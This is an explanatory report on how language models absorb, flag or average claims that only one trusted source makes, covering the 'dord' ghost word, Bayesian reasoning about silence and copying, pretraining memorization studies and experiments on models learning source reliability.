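# How language models weigh a lone claim from a highly trusted source

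## What a lone claim is and how much belief it deserves

A lone claim is a statement that one source makes and no other source independently confirms or repeats. Respected dictionaries, encyclopedias and official publications occasionally contain such claims. A large language model, which is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of documents, usually has these works in its training data, and a person or a search tool may later give it the same works to read. A lone claim in one of them may be a fact that only one careful compiler recorded, or it may be a mistake.

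The second edition of Webster's New International Dictionary, published in 1934, mistakenly listed "dord" as a noun meaning density in physics and chemistry. Merriam-Webster's *How a Ghost Word Appeared in the Dictionary* traces the entry to a slip of paper dated July 31, 1931, on which a chemistry consultant had written "D or d" to show that the letter could stand for density. The dictionary's staff normally left spaces between the letters of a term on a slip to make room for stress and syllable marks, so an editor read "D or d" as a single word and marked it for boldface. Another editor added a pronunciation, and the etymologist and proofreader let the entry through. An editor discovered the error in 1939 and wrote an urgent correction, but the entry remained until 1947.

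Lexicographers call such an entry a ghost word. Smithsonian magazine's *Being in the Dictionary Doesn't Always Mean Something's a Word* reports that no physicist or chemist had ever used dord, and the publisher's files held no example of it. Other false entries are deliberate. The 2005 edition of the New Oxford American Dictionary contained an invented word, "esquivalience". Curzan (2014), in *Dictionaries and the idea of "real words"*, recounts that a magazine writer found it only by sorting through 3,128 entries under E and consulting six lexicographers. Publishers plant these entries to catch plagiarists, since a rival who prints one must have copied it, as an encyclopedia editor explains in a magazine piece quoted on the blog Language Hat.

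### How a model meets a claim

A model can come across the dord entry in two quite different ways.

The entry may be in the model's training data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in a collection of documents. If the 1934 page is among them, pretraining slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the page becomes a little easier to predict. Finetuning, which trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, can also add a claim to the weights. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a document in its input.

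The entry may instead appear in the model's context, which is the text available to it while it answers, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any attached documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to the context without changing the weights. So a model can have the dord page in its context but no trace of the word in its weights, or the reverse.

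Researchers have mostly studied what happens when these stores of information disagree, which they call a knowledge conflict. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sort the disagreements into three kinds, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses their division:

| Kind of conflict | What disagrees | How it might look with dord |
|---|---|---|
| Context-memory | A document in the context and the model's parametric knowledge | The user pastes in the 1934 page; the model has learned that dord was an error |
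| Inter-context | Two documents in the context | A search returns the 1934 page and an article on ghost words |
| Intra-memory | Parts of the parametric knowledge itself | The model defines dord when asked one way and rejects it when asked another |

Context-memory conflict has been studied the most. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names changes in the world since the model's training as a prevalent cause. This kind of conflict also arises when somebody plants misinformation where a model will read it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) separates disagreements between documents into six types, including plain misinformation, differences of date, and differences of perspective. It tested seven models on 5,781 samples and found that all still had trouble resolving such conflicts, and that they consistently favored whichever evidence came earlier in the context.

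Intra-memory conflict comes mainly from inconsistent training data, so it is the most likely kind of conflict when a model learns a lone claim in pretraining alongside documents that deny it. It is also the least explored kind, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) identifies only two notable earlier studies.

### Absorbing, flagging and averaging

Three words describe what a model does with a lone claim. Each needs a definition tight enough for an experimenter to count cases.

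A model absorbs a claim when it treats the claim as true and answers related questions accordingly. Reciting the dord entry when asked what the 1934 dictionary contains shows only that the model remembers the entry. A better test is to ask for a four-letter synonym for density, or whether dord is a legitimate play in a word game, without mentioning the dictionary. The measure of absorption is the share of such answers that assume the claim is true, compared with the share before the model was exposed to the claim.

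To flag a claim is to tell the reader that it is uncorroborated, disputed or doubtful, or to decline to answer because of it. The measure is the share of answers that carry such a warning. A model that hedges about everything would score perfectly on doubtful claims, so the experimenter also has to count its warnings on well-supported claims as a control. Flagging also comes in degrees. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models could detect a conflict, identify the conflicting passages, and give a distinct answer for each side. The models of that time were good at the first task and much weaker at the other two. These tasks involve claims that something else contradicts. Warning that no other source has reported a claim is a different task, because the text contains no conflicting passage to find.

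A model averages when it gives an answer, or a spread of probability over answers, that lies between the lone claim and the other evidence. For example, if one almanac gives a town 40,000 people, every other source gives 30,000, and the model answers 33,000, it has averaged. There is no halfway answer for dord, since a word either exists or does not, so averaging can show up only in the probabilities. An experimenter can read these directly from the model's output or estimate them by asking the same question many times. Suppose the model accepts dord in four answers out of ten and rejects it in six, each time confidently and without a warning. It has averaged across the ten answers without flagging the claim to any reader.

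### Contradicted claims and uncorroborated claims

A claim can be alone because other sources contradict it or because they don't mention it. Most of the confusion about how models should treat a lone claim comes from conflating these two situations. In the first, for example, the almanac gives 40,000 and the census gives 30,000. The mistaken 1934 dictionary entry for "dord" is an example of the second. No rival dictionary contradicted it, because dictionaries don't list words that don't exist.

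The three kinds of knowledge conflict all belong to the first situation. If every other source is silent, nothing disagrees with the claim, so there is no conflict to classify. The eleven datasets that Xu and colleagues list also leave out this case. Five set a document against the model's parametric knowledge, five set documents against one another, and one tests for inconsistency within the model.

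Part of the reason is probably that contradictions are easier to set up than uncorroborated claims. An experimenter can create a contradiction by swapping one name for another in a passage or by having a language model write a counter-version, and several of these datasets were made this way. The experimenter still has to check each model's existing knowledge, since a passage that contradicts one model's knowledge may agree with another's. For an uncorroborated claim, the experimenter must know that the model was trained on nothing about the point from any other source, which is hard to establish when the training data includes much of the public web.

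### How much belief a lone claim deserves

Probability theory offers a standard against which to compare what models do. It describes what a careful reader should conclude, and makes no assumption about what goes on inside a model. The rule works with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(source asserts it, if true) / P(source asserts it, if false)

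The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) uses this rule to ask how much a layperson should learn from the opinions of people whose subject he cannot judge. Anyone reading a reference work is in a similar position.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The claim then appears in a respected reference, and the reader judges that the reference is 50 times more likely to print such a claim if it is true than if it is false. The odds become 50 to 9, or about 85%. That is a large increase from one source, but a reader who treats every claim of this kind as settled will still be wrong about one time in seven. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the same ratio of 50, a claim that began at 1% reaches only about 34%, and one that began at 50% reaches 98%.

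The amount of belief a claim deserves then depends on the ratio, which depends on source reliability, or how often the source is right. A reader sees source credibility instead, which is how believable the source appears apart from what it asserts in the case at hand. Credibility and reliability can differ, which matters for language models because they tend to prefer institutional sources. Goldman suggests that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence of real expertise, and responds to the objection that a layperson cannot mark an expert's answers by noting that some can be checked later. Few people today could work out whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know.

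A dictionary's good overall record can mislead about a particular entry. Merriam-Webster calls dord its only ghost word, which is an excellent record for a dictionary of that size. But an entry with no etymology and no example of use belongs to a much smaller and more doubtful group, and the ratio should reflect that group's record.

### When silence counts

Suppose the reader in the invented example checks five other references and finds no mention of the fact. Each would have mentioned it with probability 0.3 if it were true, independently of the others, and none would have mentioned it if it were false. The chance that all five omit a true fact is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. Multiplying the odds of 50 to 9 by this number lowers the probability that the claim is true from 85% to about 48%.

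The result in this example depends mostly on the figure of 0.3, the chance that a reference would have mentioned a true fact. The table varies only that chance.

| Chance that each reference would mention a true fact | Belief after one silent reference | Belief after five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 84% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 36% | below 0.01% |

A claim's absence from other sources therefore counts against it only if we would expect those sources to mention it. If a parish history gives the year a village got its first pump, the date's absence from every national encyclopedia is almost no evidence against it. But if a general dictionary gives a common term for density that no physics textbook contains, the absence is close to decisive. Logic textbooks often treat arguments from missing evidence as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from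 ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate reasoning and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, uses a method from the philosopher Timothy McGrew to estimate the chance that a source would mention a fact if it were true. That chance is roughly the product of three probabilities, namely that the author noticed the fact, that he then recorded it, and that the record survived and reached us. If each is 0.9, silence should raise a reader's disbelief from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, the product is only about 0.3, and disbelief rises to just under 0.6. For a language model, the third probability is the chance that the text got into the training data or the search results. A reference may well have mentioned the fact in a volume that nobody scanned.

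A source's silence is even weaker evidence when we know the source only second hand. Milstead's subject is a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius does not report Papias as mentioning them. The argument assumes that Papias would have noticed the Gospels and written about them, that his writing would have survived, and that the same three conditions would then have held for Eusebius's report of it. If each of the six conditions has a probability of 0.6, the silence raises a reader's belief that Papias did not know the Gospels from 0.5 to about 0.51. A model that reads only summaries of the reference works is in much the same position.

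A contradiction lowers belief far more than silence does. If the reader is at 85% and one other, equally reliable reference denies the claim outright, its ratio of 50 against the claim exactly cancels the first reference's ratio of 50 in favor, and the reader returns to 10%. About eleven silent references, each with a 0.3 chance of mentioning the claim if it were true, would have the same effect.

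### Why copies add nothing

Corroboration is support from a second source that did not copy the first. Dord kept reappearing for years in the dictionaries of what Snopes calls "careless compilers", but these copied entries did not corroborate it. On the invented figures, a reader who treated one of those dictionaries as an independent source would move from 85% to 99.6%, when they should stay at 85%.

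Goldman shows why. When a second source agrees with the first, the reader should multiply the odds by one further fraction:

P(second asserts it, if the first does and it is true) / P(second asserts it, if the first does and it is false)

If a follower believes whatever his guru believes, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. The fraction is also 1 for a compiler who copies 40% of another dictionary's entries without checking any of them, because he is as likely to copy a false entry as a true one. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". The pronunciation editor who worked on dord was in effect one, because his mark added no evidence beyond the slip itself.

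The second source doesn't have to be fully independent to be useful. It can start from the first source's reasons and test them, as long as doing so gives it some chance of rejecting a false claim that the first accepted. If a compiler repeats 80% of the true entries he sees and 40% of the false ones, his agreement doubles the odds that an entry is true and raises the reader's confidence from 85% to about 92%.

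Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions which are not independent can sometimes add weight, and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute is about how far the principle extends. For instance, a compiler's decision to copy one dictionary and not another might indicate which deserves trust, but that gives no reason to count a mechanical reprint as a second independent source.

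Copying also makes silence weaker evidence. The fall from 85% to 48% assumed that each of the five references chose independently what to include. Goldman doubts that independence is a safe default, because people in the same field so often draw on the same third party. If all five references took their list of topics from one older work, their silence counts as a single omission, and the reader should still give the claim a probability of about 80%.

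## How a claim found in few documents enters a model's weights

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text slightly more probable given the tokens before it. It does this whether the text is true, false or copied, and has no step that assesses how credible a claim is. Training on a page containing "dord" makes that page's wording more probable in the same way as training on a page about the boiling point of water. How much of a claim the model retains at the end of training depends on how often the claim recurs and what the model trains on between those occurrences.

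### What one exposure adds

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this process step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data in the exact order of use, and resumed pretraining on that data with 120 invented passages added. GPT-4 wrote the passages, one of which describes the "Zorgon-Calidus" government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times in identical wording at intervals of 100 training steps, and forty appeared ten times in a new paraphrase each time. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, here based on about 4 million tokens.

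After every step, the experimenters measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of each test sentence. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine several statements from it. The paraphrases and combinations are better tests of whether the model had absorbed the passage.

The probabilities jumped soon after the model trained on a passage, most for the original wording, less for paraphrases and least for combinations. The version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters (weights) gained more per exposure than the version with 1 billion. The same model gained no more from a passage after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. The first exposure added the most, and each later one added a roughly constant amount.

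Chang and colleagues measured these gains in the logarithm of the probability, so gains of the same size multiply the probability by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right name a probability of 1 in 10,000 and that each exposure multiplies this by 1.65. With no forgetting, ten exposures would raise the probability to about 1.5%, and the model would still almost never produce the name. Seven more would raise it to about 50%. Training can therefore strengthen a claim in the weights over many exposures before the claim appears in the model's answers.

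Nothing else in OLMo's training data describes Zorgon's government, so this evidence concerns uncorroborated claims, although a prime minister on Mars conflicts with what any model has learned about Mars. The experiment measured only probabilities, not the answers that the models would have written.

### How later training erodes the gain

Between exposures the gain shrank. The share of it that survived fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of training steps, which Chang and colleagues describe as a power law:

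share of the gain lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens forgot passages repeated word for word quickly at first and then very slowly. It lost about a quarter of the original gain (a ≈ 0.25) between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Paraphrased passages usually faded more slowly, with a decay constant *a* of about 0.21 for the original wording. Identical copies had produced larger jumps, but the two groups were at a similar level by the end of the measurements. With paraphrases, the model also did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the originals.

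If the fitted lines continue, the gain from ten identical copies disappears after roughly 105 billion further tokens, and the gain from ten paraphrases after about 234 billion. These are long extrapolations, because Chang and colleagues followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion. The figures also depend on the training set-up. When they cut the amount of text per step to a sixteenth, the figure for identical copies fell to about 3 billion tokens.

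Each copy or paraphrase of a claim strengthens it in a model's weights, even though copies add no evidence that the claim is true. A careless compiler who reprinted "dord", a nonexistent word that entered a dictionary by mistake, would have given a model another exposure to it.

### How often a claim has to appear

Chang and colleagues used the forgetting curve to propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact's appearances are so far apart that the gain from one vanishes before the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Their fitted thresholds range from 105 to 234 billion tokens, though they caution that the true values may differ. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, gaps of that length correspond to roughly 60 to 140 evenly spaced appearances, so a claim that appears once falls far short.

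Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. They then trained small models of about 40 million parameters from scratch on this mixture. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. These claims were again uncorroborated, since the biographies of each person agreed with one another and no other text mentioned that person.

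In a study of training with arithmetic that takes less compute, models trained with 4-bit numbers needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, while their average prediction error on ordinary text rose by only about 2%. Developers usually judge a training run by that average error, so they can miss a noticeable decline in how well the model retains rare facts.

For real facts, researchers have to search the training data to count how many times a model was exposed to each one. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, counting the documents in OLMo's training data that mention both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris. Across the languages, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of correct recall. The relationship was already strong after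 about 125 billion tokens of training.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best predicts whether the model knows a fact. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, and predictions based on it were right 82% of the time. Always predicting success would have done nearly as well, because the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. The general trend is therefore much better evidence than the specific cut-off. The counts may also include documents that mention France and Paris but say nothing about capitals. And the tested facts were well established, corroborated and uncontradicted, so the study shows the effect of frequency but not what happens to a claim that only one source makes.

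How well a model memorizes a text also depends on the size of the whole training collection. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted passages, biographies and test questions a controlled number of times. The models memorized a text better in the smaller collection, even when it appeared the same number of times. Wei and colleagues also inserted the texts at different phases of training in further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, and found that a model can forget a text that appears only early in training. These results fit the forgetting curve, because a larger collection puts more unrelated text between a claim's appearances.

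### Rare claims in larger models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it matters whether size helps. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references existed. Among 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, a simple formula explained 60% of the variation in quality:

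quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A larger model can therefore partly make up for a small number of publications. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the quality score by about 0.22. Across all four model families, a tenfold increase in publications on a topic raised it by about 0.08. The formula applies to whole topics and gives no estimate for a single statement in one publication.

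Larger models probably learn rare material better because common material interferes with it less. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted rare tasks, such as an unfamiliar kind of modular addition, into the pretraining of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. In the small models, updates from common material kept overwriting what the models had learned from the rare examples, so they started almost from nothing with each new example. The larger models kept part of the earlier update and built on it. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for an isolated fact, which, unlike these tasks, has no general pattern to discover.

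The best evidence on leading models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including late 2025's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper separates two abilities that most tests mix together. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the missing detail when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer ordinary questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at a certain club, and at which club a certain band first played).

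The leading models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but, without extra reasoning time, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The gap between encoding and recall was widest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. However, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised the recall figure for obscure facts by about 20 percentage points.

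A large model may thus complete the 1934 dictionary page correctly but never offer "dord" as a synonym for density. By this report's definition, such a model has stored the claim without absorbing it. It is uncertain how far the finding extends to real lone claims, because Calderon and colleagues measured obscurity by page views, and hundreds of other documents may repeat a fact from a page that few people visit. The researchers also checked their questions with web searches, which probably removed many facts that only Wikipedia asserts.

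A model often guesses when it retains too little of a claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on such errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many further facts do not appear at all, and the model will produce plausible dates for those as well. The proof therefore doesn't show that models forget whatever they have seen once. It also assumes that the training data contains no errors, so it doesn't address what happens when the only document containing a claim is wrong.

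*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls facts that occur exactly once "monofacts" and notes that earlier studies found a large gap between common and rare knowledge even as models grew. Larger models therefore need fewer exposures to learn a claim, but rare claims remain at a disadvantage.

### When the training data contains two answers

So far each claim has had the subject to itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when training text gives two incompatible answers, which makes this evidence about contradicted claims. He built a collection of 5,000 mathematics problems in which each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contain random errors. In the other they all follow one consistent false rule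 for each type of problem, for example that a(b + c) equals ab + c. He then trained models from scratch and measured how they divided their probability:

share of the correct answer = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(every possible wrong answer)]

The baseline for this measure is 50%. Each problem has one correct and one wrong solution in the training data, so a model that only reproduced those frequencies would give each solution half the probability. Only a share above 50% for the correct solution suggests that training favors the truth.

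The usual test is easier to pass. It compares the correct answer with a single wrong one and counts how often the correct answer is more probable. Suppose a problem has 12 plausible wrong answers and the model has not memorized which of them appeared in the data. It may give 50% to the correct answer and spread the other 50% evenly, at about 4% each. The correct answer then beats any single wrong answer, so the model gets a perfect score even though it does not favor the truth over the wrong answers combined.

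| Model size (parameters) | Pairwise test, random errors | Share of correct answer, random errors | Share of correct answer, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer received 59.0% of the probability against random errors, 9 points above the baseline. The pairwise test suggested a lead of 37 points. Small models also assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so their low shares for the correct answer do not show a preference for errors.

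The models showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule at any size. The shares fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts are more probable. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the largest of these models reached 49.3%. Models of up to 3 billion parameters had similar results, with 54 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against the consistent rule. The models somewhat preferred the correct answer over one false rule of a different construction, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

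An earlier version of the paper argued that models favor whichever set of answers is simpler to describe. Krestnikov withdrew that argument after his own checks. It had rested mainly on a jump in the pairwise score from 47% to 79% when he replaced one false rule with two, but on the stricter measure, the correct answer's share stayed at about 48%.

Frequency strongly affected which answer the model preferred. It preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Errors that differed from each other did less harm. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the model still preferred the correct answer 36% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This difference also matters for poisoned documents, because their writers can make the false claims agree.

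### What this implies for a lone claim

The following is an inference, because none of these experiments followed a single encyclopedia entry through the training of a large model. If one almanac gives a town 40,000 people and nine independent sources give 30,000, a model that reproduces frequencies will put about 10% of its probability on 40,000. A reader may never see this averaging, because a system that always prints the most probable answer will output 30,000 every time. A system that samples from the probabilities will output 40,000 about one time in ten.

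If the nine other sources disagree among themselves, the almanac's figure faces weaker competition. But it probably won't have the extra advantage that correct answers had in Krestnikov's experiment, because a town's population can't be worked out from a general rule. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from thousands of other problems and apply them to a new one.

An uncorroborated claim has no conflicting answer in the training data, but the model may still fall back on its general guess about such things, and it forgets some of the claim after each exposure. If the claim appears often enough to overcome both, the model should come to state it as readily as an established fact that appears about as often. Otherwise, the model will guess or answer more vaguely. Either way, ordinary next-token training doesn't add a warning that only one source made the claim, unless the documents themselves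 contain such warnings.

### How developers change a claim's exposure

Developers alter these frequencies before training begins. They filter web pages for quality, remove duplicates, and may repeat favored collections. A reference work's reputation can thus influence a model indirectly, by affecting how often its pages appear in the training data.

Outsiders can inspect how the training data for the Hubble models was filtered. Wei and colleagues started from DCLM-baseline, a public collection that another team made by running a quality-scoring model over a large archive of the web and removing repeated text. The base text came to more than 500 billion tokens, all from filtered web pages, with no separate, more heavily weighted share for encyclopedias. A claim in a reference work therefore appears in training about as many times as there are differently worded pages that carry it. Removing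 duplicates brings training a little closer to treating copies as no extra evidence, but a reworded entry will usually get through the filter.

Repetition has the opposite effect, and it takes up very little of the training data. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted, some up to 256 times, made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token collection and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models' general abilities did not suffer. Heavy repetition did do damage in earlier work they cite, but there the repeated text exceeded 3% of the data. A developer could therefore repeat a small reference work hundreds of times with almost no harm to the model's general abilities.

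Calderon and colleagues call Wikipedia a trusted reference that developers are likely to prioritize in pretraining. This remains an assumption for the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the training data private.

A model may not retain a claim that appears in only one source, even if it trains on that source several times. Suppose an encyclopedia contains 5 billion tokens and a developer includes it four times in a training run of 15 trillion. The encyclopedia would make up about 0.13% of the data, and the model would see each claim four times, 3.75 trillion tokens apart if the passes are evenly spaced. By Chang and colleagues' estimates, the model would lose what it gained from each pass long before the next. Larger models forget less, and a model would retain much more from four passes near the end of training, so the timing of the passes could matter as much as their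 number.

Repetition also strengthens every entry in the collection equally, including its ghost words. The model would need some sign of where each text came from, such as a source label or a web address, for training to give a reliable work more credit than an unreliable one that appears just as often.

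## Whether training teaches models to trust reliable sources

That sign can be as simple as a meaningless string of letters at the start of a sentence. Suppose sentences beginning with one string consistently agree with the rest of the training text, while those beginning with another conflict with it. Ordinary next-token training can then lead a model to absorb new claims more readily when they begin with the first string. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn, though nobody designed the training to teach it.

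Small, artificial experiments show fairly clearly that training can teach models to trust reliable sources. There is much weaker evidence that a respected name in a document gives its claims an advantage during training, and the most direct test found no advantage.

### Two invented sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. They wrote six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced the names with random aliases, so the model could use what it had already learned about a person only if it linked the alias to that person.

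The training data also contained definitions, short examples that link an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string. One tag stood for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one. Since both tags were random, pretraining could not have given the model a reason to prefer either.

Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "plmokn". In the first stage of finetuning, the model trains on the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate examples, on questions about xyz with answers that are true of Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. It also trains on "plmokn abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are false of Socrates and might place abc in the UK. Each tag introduces about 1,000 people. In the main experiment, definitions tagged "qwerty" are always right and those tagged "plmokn" are always wrong.

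In the second stage, the model trains on definitions of new aliases for new people, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "plmokn qwe Curie", but on no questions about them. The experimenters then ask about the aliases and count an answer as correct if it fits the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one, whereas a model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both. In the paper's illustration, the model answers that qwe was a king, although the definition implies a scientist.

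This second stage tests uncorroborated claims, which few experiments do. The model trains on one definition of bgn ten times. No other text identifies bgn, and nothing contradicts the definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences they found "small but significant". The gap between the tags persisted across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases, and it was wider when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. During training, the model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition equally well. The tags therefore affected how much the model absorbed the definitions, but apparently not how well it memorized them.

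The gap first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the experiment depends on background knowledge. A small model may not have learned that Socrates never lived in the UK. The gap also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models, and with questions about films and books. In T5, which has a different architecture, it was clear in one two-stage test but absent in another.

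Word order also mattered. The effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition, because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A dictionary entry has the favorable order, with the headword before the meaning, but a model that learned the entry for "dord" might still fail to produce the word when asked for a term that means density.

### When a reliable source is wrong

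Real reference works are sometimes wrong. To imitate this, the experimenters let each tag sometimes introduce the opposite kind of definition in the first stage. When a tag carried no information about whether a definition was right, the model ignored it and relied on whether the definition fitted the answers about that alias. The gap between the tags grew as they became more reliable.

When the tag was 95% reliable, it influenced the model more than the evidence about the particular alias did. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on five answers about each alias that showed whether its definition was true. The false definitions with the reliable tag, which those answers contradicted, are the closest laboratory counterpart to a rare error in an excellent dictionary. A careful reader would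 trust the reliable source at first, but would change their mind after five answers that contradicted it.

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that had not appeared in earlier training. When the experimenters asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model was most accurate for definitions with this new tag, less accurate for those with the reliable tag, and least accurate for those with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, without giving extra credit to the reliable one. If so, a respected encyclopedia would have an advantage over a site with a record of errors but none over an anonymous page.

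However, merging the two stages into a single training run changed the order, and the reliable tag beat the unseen one. Pretraining is more like the single run, since it mixes claims that other documents confirm with claims that no other document mentions. The anomaly is therefore a reason for caution about how the effect works, but it doesn't show that training never leads models to trust reliable sources more.

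### How a tag could change learning

One possible mechanism involves gradients. The gradient of a training example is the direction in which that example pushes the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also improves the model's predictions on the other. The experimenters measured this similarity for aliases that the model had not yet trained on:

alignment = average of cos(gradient of a definition, gradient of a question about the same alias)

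The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Training on "qwerty bgn Darwin" therefore raised the probability of correct answers about bgn more than training on "plmokn qwe Curie" did for qwe. A different measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no such advantage, probably because the gradients for the reliable tag were also larger.

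Theory suggests that training on small batches of examples encourages alignment. The effect did shrink as the batches grew, and it practically disappeared when one batch held the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy on everything else fell too, so the cause is still unclear. It is also unclear how much of the effect would survive in pretraining, where a single batch may contain millions of tokens.

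Another possibility is that the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and learns to draw on those stored in the way associated with the reliable tag. To test this, the experimenters trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity while it answered a question about that alias. The classifier failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers.

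If the source of a claim affects how much a model learns from the claim but leaves no trace the model can access, the model may discount a claim from a bad source without being able to flag the reason for the reader.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say their main limitation is that they can't conclusively explain the effect. They also used only toy datasets, and left others to reproduce it with the kind of data real models train on.

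### Two news sources that disagree

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets with ordinary names, TechNews and BusinessNews, each described every chatbot, and they always disagreed about what it did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other and so provided evidence of which was right.

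The experimenters then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. For each of these, the model had only two conflicting reports and the outlets' track records on the first 40 chatbots. This evidence is therefore about claims that another outlet contradicts.

| How often TechNews was right | How often BusinessNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
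| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The third row is the most informative because the model matched TechNews 92% of the time, whereas reproducing the outlets' records would have matched it about 75% of the time. The model's answers mostly sided with TechNews and showed little averaging, though its underlying probabilities may have been closer together. In the last row, the model matched TechNews 60% of the time although it had no reason to prefer it, so a small part of the other figures may reflect chance or a bias toward that name.

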